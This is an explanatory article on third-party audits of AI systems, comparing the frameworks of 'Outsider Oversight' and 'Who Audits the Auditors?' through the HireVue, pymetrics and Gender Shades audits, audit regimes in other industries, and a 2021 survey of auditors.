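# Third-Party AI Audits in "Outsider Oversight" and "Who Audits the Auditors?"

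## What an AI audit is, and two disputed audits of hiring software

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, checks an automated system's behaviour against a stated expectation, standard or claim. The system may rank job applicants, match faces or score defendants' risk of reoffending. The auditor may work for the company that built the system, be paid by that company as an outside contractor, or have no dealings with it. Interest in such audits grew in the late 2010s, after journalists and academics showed that several widely used systems made more mistakes about some racial groups than about others. Companies began to hire auditors and legislators began to write audits into bills, but there was no settled view of what an auditor should examine or how independent the auditor should be from the auditee, the company or agency whose system is being examined.

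The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote two papers from 2022 that address that gap. She published *Who Audits the Auditors?* with Sasha Costanza-Chock and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency held in Seoul in June 2022. To learn who audits AI systems, what methods they use and what obstacles they face, the three catalogued, surveyed and interviewed people in the field. A version released in October 2023 adds two authors, Emma Harvey of Cornell University and the independent researcher Martha Czernuszenko, so citations of the paper disagree about who wrote it.

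The second paper, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), appeared in August 2022 at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Oxford. *Outsider Oversight* asks how to design institutions so that outsiders can hold AI companies to account, and looks for answers in older audit systems, such as those for company accounts, pollution and nursing homes. Raji's co-authors were Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, all of Stanford University.

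### Audits, impact assessments and the three parties

For Raji and colleagues, an audit compares what a product does with what someone has said it should do. An algorithmic impact assessment asks more open-ended questions about the consequences of using a system and the trade-offs its makers accepted, and the organisation being assessed usually carries it out. An audit of a hiring tool might check whether women and men pass at similar rates, while an impact assessment might also ask whether an employer should use the tool at all. The distinction is less clear in practice. The non-profit Business for Social Responsibility's study of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which the paper gives as an example of a third-party audit, was a human rights impact assessment.

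Both papers sort audits into first-, second- and third-party. They agree only about the first.

| Type | *Outsider Oversight* | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | A company audits its own product | An internal team does the audit | No conflict |
| Second-party | The other side of a contract, such as a customer, does the audit or hires someone to do it | A contractor does the audit | Whether the auditor acts for the customer or for the auditee |
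| Third-party | An "ostensibly independent" body, engaged specifically for the audit, does it | Someone with no contractual tie to the auditee does it | Whether the auditee may hire the auditor |

The disagreement is odd because *Who Audits the Auditors?* credits its scheme to a 2022 work by Raji and others, evidently *Outsider Oversight*. That paper includes the missing idea under another name, separating internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the auditee, from external oversight, by people with no such tie. A consultant paid by the auditee can therefore conduct a third-party audit that counts as internal oversight. *Outsider Oversight* also says that investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits are "not conventionally considered audits per se", while *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats these as the model third-party audits.

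### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates through video interviews. Its predictive scoring had drawn criticism, above all for analysing candidates' faces, though only about 20% of HireVue's customers used the scoring in early 2021, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In a January 2021 press release announcing the outcome, HireVue quoted ORCAA as saying that HireVue's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

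The work behind that sentence was narrow. According to Alex Engler, who compared the two hiring audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA read HireVue's documentation for a single assessment and concluded from it that the assessment met a legal bar for non-discrimination. It then talked with HireVue's staff and with outsiders about possible improvements. It did not independently analyse HireVue's data or test its models. Its report acknowledged that the assessment was not representative of HireVue's models and that the audit had left out the types most likely to show bias.

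HireVue denies that it misled anyone. The company told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the press release specified the scenario ORCAA had examined, a test for early-career candidates. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, added that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case and that HireVue had not limited its access. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit, so only HireVue's account of who chose the narrow scope is public.

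HireVue also said that it had made the report public, but VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement before opening the eight-page document. Engler calls this a non-disclosure agreement, as do Costanza-Chock and colleagues. Such an agreement lets a sceptic check the press release against the report but makes it hard to tell anyone else about a mismatch.

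The interviews were probably the more useful half. One participant worried that facial analysis would flag people in head or face coverings for human review more often than others, a problem that a comparison of pass rates by race and sex could easily miss. HireVue had already decided to phase the feature out. But asking stakeholders about their worries is closer to an impact assessment than to what *Outsider Oversight* calls an audit, and Engler suggests that the whole exercise might count only as a case study or review under clear professional standards.

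### pymetrics and Northeastern University

The second disputed audit was much more thorough. The start-up pymetrics screened job applicants with twelve computer games. An employer's existing staff played the games first, and a model learned to distinguish the strong performers, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. Applicants then played, and the model scored them by how closely they resembled the strong performers. The company promised that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, the lowest pass rate of any group must be at least 80% of the highest. If 50% of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women must pass.

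In summer 2020 a team from Northeastern University under Christo Wilson examined whether the company kept this promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the result as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* at FAccT in March 2021. The team had access to the source code, internal manuals and eight of the notebooks in which pymetrics staff build models: a blank template, six from recent client projects and one complete project with its data. They used this material to investigate five questions.

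- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It does, for two gender and five racial or ethnic categories.
- Do the models take race or gender as an input? They do not; those data serve only to test a finished model.
- Could a client slip a biased model past the test by supplying corrupt data? The auditors tried with malicious data sets and failed. Either the software found a fair model anyway or it could not proceed.
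- Could an employee release a biased model? Nothing in the software prevents it. pymetrics relies on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist who reviews the first one's work, which the auditors judged reasonable.
- Do the company's ways of cleaning data distort the test? Gaps in the data fell unevenly across groups, but when the auditors filled them by other methods the model they re-tested still passed.

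Wilson and colleagues declared that pymetrics had passed, within limits that they spelled out, some of which came from the contract. Before starting, they agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations of groups such as Black women. Without that last test, an audit can miss a large disparity. If four groups of applicants are equally large, and 50% of white men, white women and Black men pass but only 32% of Black women do, then women pass at 41% and men at 50%, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio of Black to white applicants is the same. Both ratios clear the rule's threshold of 0.8, although Black women pass at less than two-thirds the rate of everyone else. According to the joint paper, pymetrics was interested in such combinations but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators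 do not recognise.

The auditors also did not assess whether the games predict good work, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. They assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith. The company selected the sample notebooks, mostly at random by its own account, and the auditors relied mainly on a live demonstration to check that these matched what it actually used. Engler thought the audit far more thorough than HireVue's, but one of his criteria is that auditors should generally not assume good faith.

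pymetrics paid for the work. Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement* with the company, the price was $104,465 in three instalments, the last due within thirty days of the project's end. The summary of the auditors' own report, which Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, wrote for the company, describes the payments as "up-front", while a later passage correctly speaks of instalments. The safeguard that the auditors stress is that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings. The contract also let pymetrics read drafts thirty days ahead, remove trade secrets and have any repairs it made recorded in the text, but not edit the findings or stop their publication.

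The conference article's authorship caused more trouble than the audit's funding. Wilson notes in *Algorithm Audits*, the web page that collects the contract, budget and other papers, that the audit team alone wrote the report to the company. But four of the article's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli, and Kelly Trindel, whom the contract names as the company's technical representative. According to a footnote, the company's staff contributed to the article's background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results.

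Many members of the FAccT community then signed an open letter, Costanza-Chock and colleagues report, objecting that pymetrics was marketing a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had funded and its own employees had co-written. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, cite what is apparently the same letter, which they helped to write, as a private message to the conference's executive committee of December 2021. Their article makes the fuller case. The company defined the scope, they argue, and the auditors accepted its narrow idea of fairness. They also note that Wilson sat on the executive committee when FAccT accepted the paper. (They disclose a tie of their own, a social relationship with the founder of a competitor of pymetrics.)

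Young and colleagues also doubt that the paper would have appeared if pymetrics had failed the audit. The contract protected the auditors' right to publish unfavorable results, which partly addresses this concern. The concern remains for the joint article, because the auditors and pymetrics agreed to write it only after the audit, when both knew the company had passed.

### The case for a cooperative audit

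Wilson and colleagues call their method a cooperative audit, and they had anticipated most of these objections. Their main argument is that auditors need inside access, because an outsider who can only feed a system inputs and watch the outputs cannot establish that every path through the code leads to the fairness test, or that a second employee signs off each model. A company will show its code only to someone who promises to keep it secret, and the auditors considered that promise acceptable as long as it covered only code, data and manuals. To preserve some surprise, they did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned.

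The pymetrics auditors argue that working unpaid would set a bad precedent. If only free audits count as objective, only people with other income can be auditors, and graduate students end up doing skilled work for free. The auditors routed the money through the university as a grant and published the contract so that readers could judge the arrangement. Much of the criticism draws on facts that they disclosed, which counts in their favour; nobody could criticise the HireVue audit in the same detail. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the pymetrics audit as an example of good accountability. That seems too generous, because pymetrics helped to choose the questions, but the audit does show what inside access can establish.

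### Gender Shades, an audit without permission

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces by gender. They did not ask the companies' permission. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each face by gender and skin type, and ran the photographs through the services. No service had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% at Microsoft to 34.7% at IBM. The method required no source code or contract, but it could not show why the systems failed, and outsiders who test a company's system this way can face legal threats.

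Raji told The Markup that the audit named the companies to start a public conversation, and called it "a bit sad" that accountability should depend so much on outcry. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for their 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of those women. The contrast suggests that being named publicly pushed the three companies to act, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so the comparison doesn't show how much those two had improved without being named.

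The effect on government is harder to establish. Raji and colleagues write that before 2019 and the intervention of Gender Shades, the US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition. It therefore took years to notice that the software misidentified white men far less often than Asian and African American people, by a factor of up to 100. The order of events is consistent with their account that outsiders prompted the agency, but does not prove it. The two tests also differed, because NIST tested whether software can identify a person, while Gender Shades tested whether it can tell a woman from a man.

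### One label, very different audits

Under the definitions in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the HireVue and pymetrics audits are second-party, because the auditee hired the auditor, and Gender Shades is third-party. *Outsider Oversight* nearly reverses this. ORCAA and the Northeastern team were outside bodies engaged specifically to conduct an audit, so by the paper's wording both conducted third-party audits, which it counts as internal oversight. Gender Shades is external oversight and, by the paper's convention, not an audit. The paper does not apply this scheme consistently. It refers to "the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit" and cites HireVue as a warning about conflicts of interest in first- and second-party audits.

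Neither set of terms distinguishes the HireVue audit from the pymetrics audit, though the two were very different. HireVue's auditor read documents about a single product, and its report sat behind a non-disclosure agreement. The pymetrics auditor attacked the code with false data, and its report is on the web with the contract and budget. Independence from the audited company doesn't determine how much an auditor can find out either, since the Gender Shades team was the most independent of the three and saw the least of the systems it tested. Raji and colleagues concede that the terms are uncertain, and take this as a reason to examine how each audit is arranged: who selects and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens to the findings.

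## "Outsider Oversight": lessons from audits in other industries

Before either paper appeared, Raji presented a plan for outside auditors at a November 2021 conference of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes its three parts. A national incident reporting system would collect reports of harm from algorithms to help decide what to audit first. An independent audit oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise the work. Companies would have to give certified auditors access to their data, and a regulator would arrange that access. Raji thought the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could play a key role. The FTC already had legal power to obtain information from companies, a database of incidents and a process for vetting outside auditors.

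*Outsider Oversight* also includes all three parts, but it does not give the FTC the leading role. Raji and colleagues purposely leave open whether the reforms should come through legislation, regulation, enforcement or the industry's own rules. They add evidence from other industries about which arrangements work.

### Thirteen programmes, five design features

"Outsider Oversight" surveys 13 audit programmes, mainly from US regulation. Two are first-party, one is second-party and ten are third-party, and their subjects range from toys and organic food to clinical trials and greenhouse gases. Raji and colleagues compare them on five features, which form the rows of the table below. The columns show two of the third-party systems. One is the auditing of public companies' accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. The other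 is the health inspections that nursing homes must pass to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes.

| Feature | Financial audits under Sarbanes-Oxley | Nursing home inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Every public company, each year; financial reports and the controls behind them | Every participating home, each year, and more often after complaints or poor results |
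| Independence | The company chooses and pays a private auditor; the lead partner must rotate | The government chooses and pays public inspectors; no rotation rule |
| Access | Site visits, financial statements, governance records | Site visits, clinical records, surveys, interviews |
| Professional standards | Auditors need accreditation, and the PCAOB inspects their work | Inspectors work for state agencies and need no separate accreditation |
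| After the audit | Auditors may recommend changes; the public can look up audit reports in a federal database | Inspectors may recommend changes; results are public |

The company's auditor has a client to lose and the nursing home inspector does not. Sarbanes-Oxley left that conflict of interest in place and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to watch the auditors. The same pattern runs through the survey. In six of the ten third-party programmes the auditee picks and pays a private auditor, and all six require accreditation. Government staff do the checking in the other four. (The survey's appendix swaps two descriptions, giving the Food and Drug Administration's drug surveillance programme the text about telecoms equipment and the reverse.)

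Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the auditee chooses the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and can ignore the result.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment in the paper comes from India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet a plant could often buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

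Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of these under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
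- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, a step the researchers call a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 93% of plants within the limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution from the plants then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, gives this fall as 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest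 plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

Raji and colleagues summarise the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when "a common pool of government distributed funding" paid for them, but the researchers had raised the money for the study. The larger problem is that the trial changed auditors' assignment, pay and back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects, so the trial does not isolate the effect of who pays. They have weaker evidence that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. They also reason that central payment would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

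The trial is therefore good evidence for the reforms as a package. A legislator who only moved AI auditors' fees into a central fund could not count on the same result. Gujarat adopted a different mix of reforms. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors to plants at random and the plants have paid a fixed price.

### Complaints, rotation and public results

Complaints can direct inspectors to the right places. David Stevenson found in 2006 that complaints about US nursing homes predicted how the homes would do at later inspections. But some people are less likely to complain than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report bad streets to city hotlines, and researchers found a similar bias in complaints to the federal consumer finance agency, although the agency's early complaints seem, if anything, to have come more from minority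 neighbourhoods. An incident reporting system for AI would have to seek out people who don't complain, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, or auditors would go wherever users complain most.

Rotating auditors is supposed to stop them from growing too friendly with their clients. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. But Brandon Gipper and colleagues found few benefits when accounting firms changed the partner in charge, apart from a rise in corrected accounts in the first two years. A new auditor also has to learn the business, which could take a long time at a company with complex data, such as a large advertising platform.

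Publishing results can backfire too. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the paper, studied restaurant hygiene grades in ten places and found that the grades were inflated and inconsistent, and that grading took time inspectors could have spent on serious hazards. But in Berlin, food businesses complied better once authorities had to disclose inspection results. Audits can also be expensive. "Outsider Oversight" gives an average cost of $2.2 million per public company for complying with Sarbanes-Oxley's financial reporting rules. That figure comes from a 2008 study of the Act's section on internal controls, so it reflects the law's early years and is a poor guide to what an AI audit would cost.

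"Outsider Oversight" draws on this record to propose a compromise it calls restricted transparency. Every audit would produce a report, the auditor would register it, and a database would offer a summary, either to everyone or to people who pass a check. Companies could keep trade secrets but could no longer hide an audit or require a non-disclosure agreement to read it, as HireVue did. The precedents only partly match this proposal. The PCAOB, for example, keeps some faults it finds in an accounting firm private if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

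### An oversight board and accredited auditors

The PCAOB is also the model for the proposed audit oversight board, which could be part of a public agency or a separate body. The board would monitor AI auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could also punish misconduct, require auditors to rotate, and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and the firm's fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely blamed for the bad audits.

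Two studies cited in the paper suggest that such a board helps. Accounting firms that the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than firms, mostly abroad, that it could not, and its inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market. Neither finding supports the further proposal that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, because companies audited by PCAOB-inspected firms still choose their own auditors. The Gujarat trial is the better precedent for that proposal.

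Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to licensing by the state, and give three reasons. First, demand for AI audits will grow, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service. Second, government lacks the staff to inspect everything itself. Third, accreditation leaves room for a regulator to supervise as well. The second reason is an argument against public inspection, not against licensing private auditors. The evidence is also indirect. It comes from research on accountants, dentists and teachers, mostly on whether stricter licensing improves their work (usually it does not), and does not compare licensing with accreditation.

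Gujarat's auditors were certified too, and they still misreported nearly a third of readings. Certification seems to mean little unless someone checks the auditors' work. One of the paper's examples includes such a check, since the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw accreditation from a food auditor who approved a supplier later linked to a disease outbreak.

"Outsider Oversight" argues that accreditation should be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. This would suit people who ask for inside access, but its effect on an uninvited test like Gender Shades is less clear. Under the proposal, professional standards would help determine when an auditor is safe from legal action, so a researcher without accreditation might be no safer than before.

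### Access and the law

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every third-party programme in their survey gives auditors some information that outsiders cannot normally get. People who study AI systems from outside often face legal threats. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and the German group AlgorithmWatch faced a legal threat over its research on Instagram. Auditors invited by a company can also see too little. When the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked factory working conditions, it missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

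Companies object that access would expose their trade secrets. "Outsider Oversight" answers that access need not be direct, and cites NIST's face recognition tests, in which, it says, companies run their models through a custom interface. But under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers send the agency an encrypted package of compiled software with everything needed to run it, and NIST runs the tests. The interface is a set of published specifications that the software must fit. NIST promises to use the package only for the test and not to share it without permission, and it publishes the results under the developer's name.

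The example still supports the argument, because NIST can measure a model's errors without reading its source code or training data. But it would matter in an audit that taking part is voluntary and that the software a developer submits need not be the version it sells.

US law in 2026 protects outside researchers only in part. One obstacle is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024) reported that the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems in October 2024. The head of the office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201, and that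 legislators or another agency might be better placed to help, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The federal telecommunications agency NTIA had supported an exemption.

Alger noted in Security magazine that the ruling, despite refusing the exemption, treats common techniques for testing AI models as lawful under Section 1201, though others may still be risky. A new round of rulemaking opened in June 2026, and petitions for new exemptions closed on 24 August, according to *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026). An exemption from copyright law would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of its terms of service.

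Other protection for researchers is patchy. Johnson's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that the security company HackerOne launched a framework in January 2026 for good-faith AI research, covering safety and unexpected behaviour as well as security. The framework is voluntary, so it helps only researchers who study the companies that adopt it. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the group Disclose.io, found that none of the ten bills included a safe harbour for security research done with the help of AI. People who test for bias may have even less protection than security researchers. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that legal protections needed to cover bias, discrimination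 and harmful outputs explicitly.

### One complaint, from report to penalty

In a hypothetical case, a landlord turns down Maria Lopez because tenant-screening software has attached another Maria Lopez's eviction to her application. She could report this to the proposed national system only if she knew the landlord used such software, so Raji and colleagues also want public disclosure of the algorithms in use.

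Staff at the system find sixty similar reports about the same vendor and pass them to a regulator. The regulator limits the audit to how often the software attaches the wrong person's record and whether this happens more to Latino applicants, a possible breach of the Fair Housing Act. The oversight board assigns an accredited auditor who does no other business with the vendor, and a central fund pays the fee. The vendor hands over a sealed copy of its software, as face recognition developers do. The auditor runs it on applicants whose true records are known and finds wrong matches for 4% of Latino applicants and 1% of the others. The full report goes to the regulator, and a summary goes into the public database. The regulator can then fine the vendor, and a second audit a year later can test whether the fix worked.

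The paper supports each of these steps but does not combine them into one procedure. It also leaves practical questions open, such as who would pay into the central fund and whether the vendor could appeal. The link between the complaint and the audit is the easiest part to leave out. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws now require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow.

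### Auditing without agreed measures

An auditor in Gujarat had a legal limit for particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a back-checker could put the same instrument in the same chimney. Tenant screening has no such limit for deciding whether an error rate of 4% is too high. Two auditors could also get different rates from the same software if they chose different applicants or disagreed about what counts as a wrong match, and then a back-check could not show which of them was careless.

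"Outsider Oversight" acknowledges that AI auditing lacks agreed expectations. It proposes starting with existing law, as in the invented case, and letting audits build up standards over time, and it cites a technical standard for facial analysis that drew directly on Gender Shades. This is plausible, though existing law can be a narrow guide. The four-fifths rule gave the pymetrics auditors a clear number but no reason to look at Black women separately. Written rules don't guarantee agreement either. Ho found that food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent, so auditors can improve before the measures are settled.

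Accreditation is harder to introduce early because the accrediting body has to know what a competent auditor does. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* describes two organisations that already offer certificates with AI audit training, and warns that more will compete with them while it remains unclear what an audit examines and how. An oversight board could set a minimum standard, but it would lack the same knowledge.

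Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that their survey is selective and that they examined each design feature separately, although the features may depend on one another. They suggest, for example, that access may matter only if the auditor is also independent. The Gujarat trial's designers likewise expected random assignment, adequate pay and back-checks to work only in combination.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues later studied when the government should do the auditing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) compares nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify, or information was sensitive. For the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the paper therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct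 part in safety-critical tests that need inside access, and that private auditors under public oversight handle most of the rest. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

That recommendation conflicts with the 2022 paper, which relies on accredited private auditors only for the riskiest systems. Private auditors would probably handle tenant-screening software. But Stein and colleagues describe who audits what in each industry. They don't measure whether the audits work, and they assume that a system succeeds when its auditors suit its risks. Neither paper can cite a trial like Gujarat's in which an AI regulator assigned the auditors and checked their results.

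## "Who Audits the Auditors?": what a survey of people in the field found

An oversight board would need to know who audits AI systems, but in 2021 nobody had counted these people. Costanza-Chock and colleagues first catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or related directly to them, then held ten interviews. The interviewees included Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA and Frida Polli of pymetrics, whose companies had each been involved in one of the two disputed hiring audits.

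An online survey followed, open from 23 September to 29 October 2021. Of the 152 people who responded, 56 (37%) had worked on an audit of an AI system. Respondents could choose more than one role. Across the whole sample, the most common roles were researcher (96) and advocate (65), and only three respondents were regulators.

The paper's main text describes a survey sent to contacts at all 189 organisations. According to the appendix, the invitations produced only 57 replies, equal to about 13% of the people in the catalogue. The other 95 respondents answered a public call on social media and in the newsletter of Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. People who read that newsletter probably favour regulation more than the field as a whole does. Most respondents were also in the United States (90 of 152), as were most of the auditors (34 of 56).

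Of the 56 auditors surveyed, 12 worked in-house (first-party), 16 were hired from outside (second-party) and 11 had no contract with the auditee (third-party). These classes cover at most 39 people, so at least 17 auditors belonged to none of them, and the paper does not explain who they were. The researchers warn that their respondents may not represent all AI auditors, and the survey is a better guide to the kinds of problems auditors face than to how common each kind is.

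### How the auditors worked

Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The paper doesn't say how many auditors answered this question, but 43 to 46 answered the neighbouring ones, so the figure probably represents three people. The rest built their own methods or adapted them to each job. One reason, according to Reid Blackman, who runs the consultancy Virtue, is that ready-made tools measure fairness by several formulas that cannot all be satisfied at once, so somebody still has to decide which one suits the case.

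Raji later helped study audit tools. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) found many tools meant to help auditors choose a standard, including 75 statements of principle and similar documents, but only 8% of the tools in this category contained any code or data. Auditors wanted standards that were both more specific to the context and more holistic, a combination that is difficult to provide.

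Of the 46 auditors who answered, 78% checked a system's accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness on sample data, while 52% checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Nineteen of the 46 (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two linked to documentation showing they had done so. "Who Audits the Auditors?" also counts 65% of auditors as considering real-world harm important. That figure seems to include the 30% who said they looked at reports of harm but did not treat them as critical.

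The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing anything. The small number of links is weaker evidence of secrecy than it seems, because the survey was anonymous and linking to their own audits would have identified the respondents.

When respondents named the best auditors, they chose people who had published audits, such as O'Neil (nine mentions) and Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji as a group (six). Costanza-Chock and colleagues infer that publishing audits does not make people trust auditors less. But publishing may only make auditors easier to think of. Two of the people named co-wrote the paper and had recruited respondents through Buolamwini's organisation. Also, the published audit that the paper credits to O'Neil is the restricted HireVue report.

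Auditors often lacked the power to make auditees act. Of the 43 who answered, 28 (65%) had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) could not require changes before a system's release. The paper also reports, again without a denominator, that 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. That figure sounds worse than it is, because it would include an auditor whose clients accepted nineteen of twenty recommendations.

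### Who could see inside the system

No in-house auditor lacked necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, but 58% of hired outside auditors did, as did 50% of outsiders with no contract. These groups are too small to show whether a contract improves access. At most 16 hired auditors answered, so 58% can only mean seven out of twelve, and the 50% represents at most five people. One different answer could have reversed the order of the two outside groups.

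The gap between in-house auditors and everyone else is more believable, and the HireVue audit fits it. An in-house audit lead at a social media company said the risk and compliance department was both the safest place for an audit team and the worst, because "everybody hates working with" it. In-house and hired auditors also reported being unable to disclose their results, while half of the outsiders always disclosed theirs. One journalist interviewed called the law the main barrier, because collecting data automatically can breach a website's terms of service and US courts disagreed about whether that is a crime.

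The two obstacles auditors ranked highest were companies not wanting an audit and the cost of one. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit firm Parity, said that some legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

### What respondents wanted, and the six recommendations

The opinion questions went to all 152 respondents. Ninety-five per cent wanted the law to require AI audits, with 53% choosing only high-stakes systems and 42% choosing all systems. Mandatory disclosure of results was also popular, and 82% supported it. Of all respondents, 42% wanted the full code, methods and results published, and 39% wanted only key metrics published. Forty-seven per cent wanted the law to define an audit explicitly, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines. O'Sullivan feared that without a definition dishonest firms would rush to sell something they called an audit, while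 O'Neil feared that a definition would be too narrow.

In the discussion, Costanza-Chock and colleagues present these results as the views of auditors, who they write are "in near-universal agreement (95%)" on mandatory audits. But nearly two-thirds of the respondents had never done an audit. The paper does not report auditors' answers separately, and the error matters more for some results than for others. About eight respondents did not support mandatory audits, so even if all eight were auditors, 48 of the 56 auditors (86%) did support them. But about 28 respondents did not support mandatory disclosure, and if all of those were auditors, the auditors were evenly divided.

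"Who Audits the Auditors?" makes six recommendations, listed below with the survey evidence for each. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the first four as broadly supported and the last two as more controversial among practitioners.

| Recommendation | Evidence from the survey | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards | Ranked first of 13 priorities; 95% of 152 in favour | Which systems, and how tightly the law should define an audit |
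| Notify people when an algorithm helps to decide about them | Ranked second | How to enforce it; companies do not always obey a similar duty in EU data protection law |
| Disclose key audit findings | 82% of 152 in favour | Open publication or access for vetted people; how much detail |
| Consider real-world harm, with standard incident reporting | Ranked third | How to make companies respond to reports |
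| Involve the people most likely to be harmed (controversial) | 41% of 46 auditors called this critical to their work | How to pay for it and turn interviews into changes to a product |
| Evaluate auditors formally and perhaps accredit them (controversial) | 75 of 152 ranked accreditation last | Whether a professional body, public agency or standards organisation should do it |

There is little evidence that involving affected people is controversial. The 41% describes what auditors did in 2021, and an auditor who did not consult tenants or job applicants may still have thought that the law should require it. The evidence of controversy is much clearer for accreditation, which the researchers recommend even though, as they acknowledge, about half of their respondents put it at the bottom of the list.

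### Accreditation and a central board

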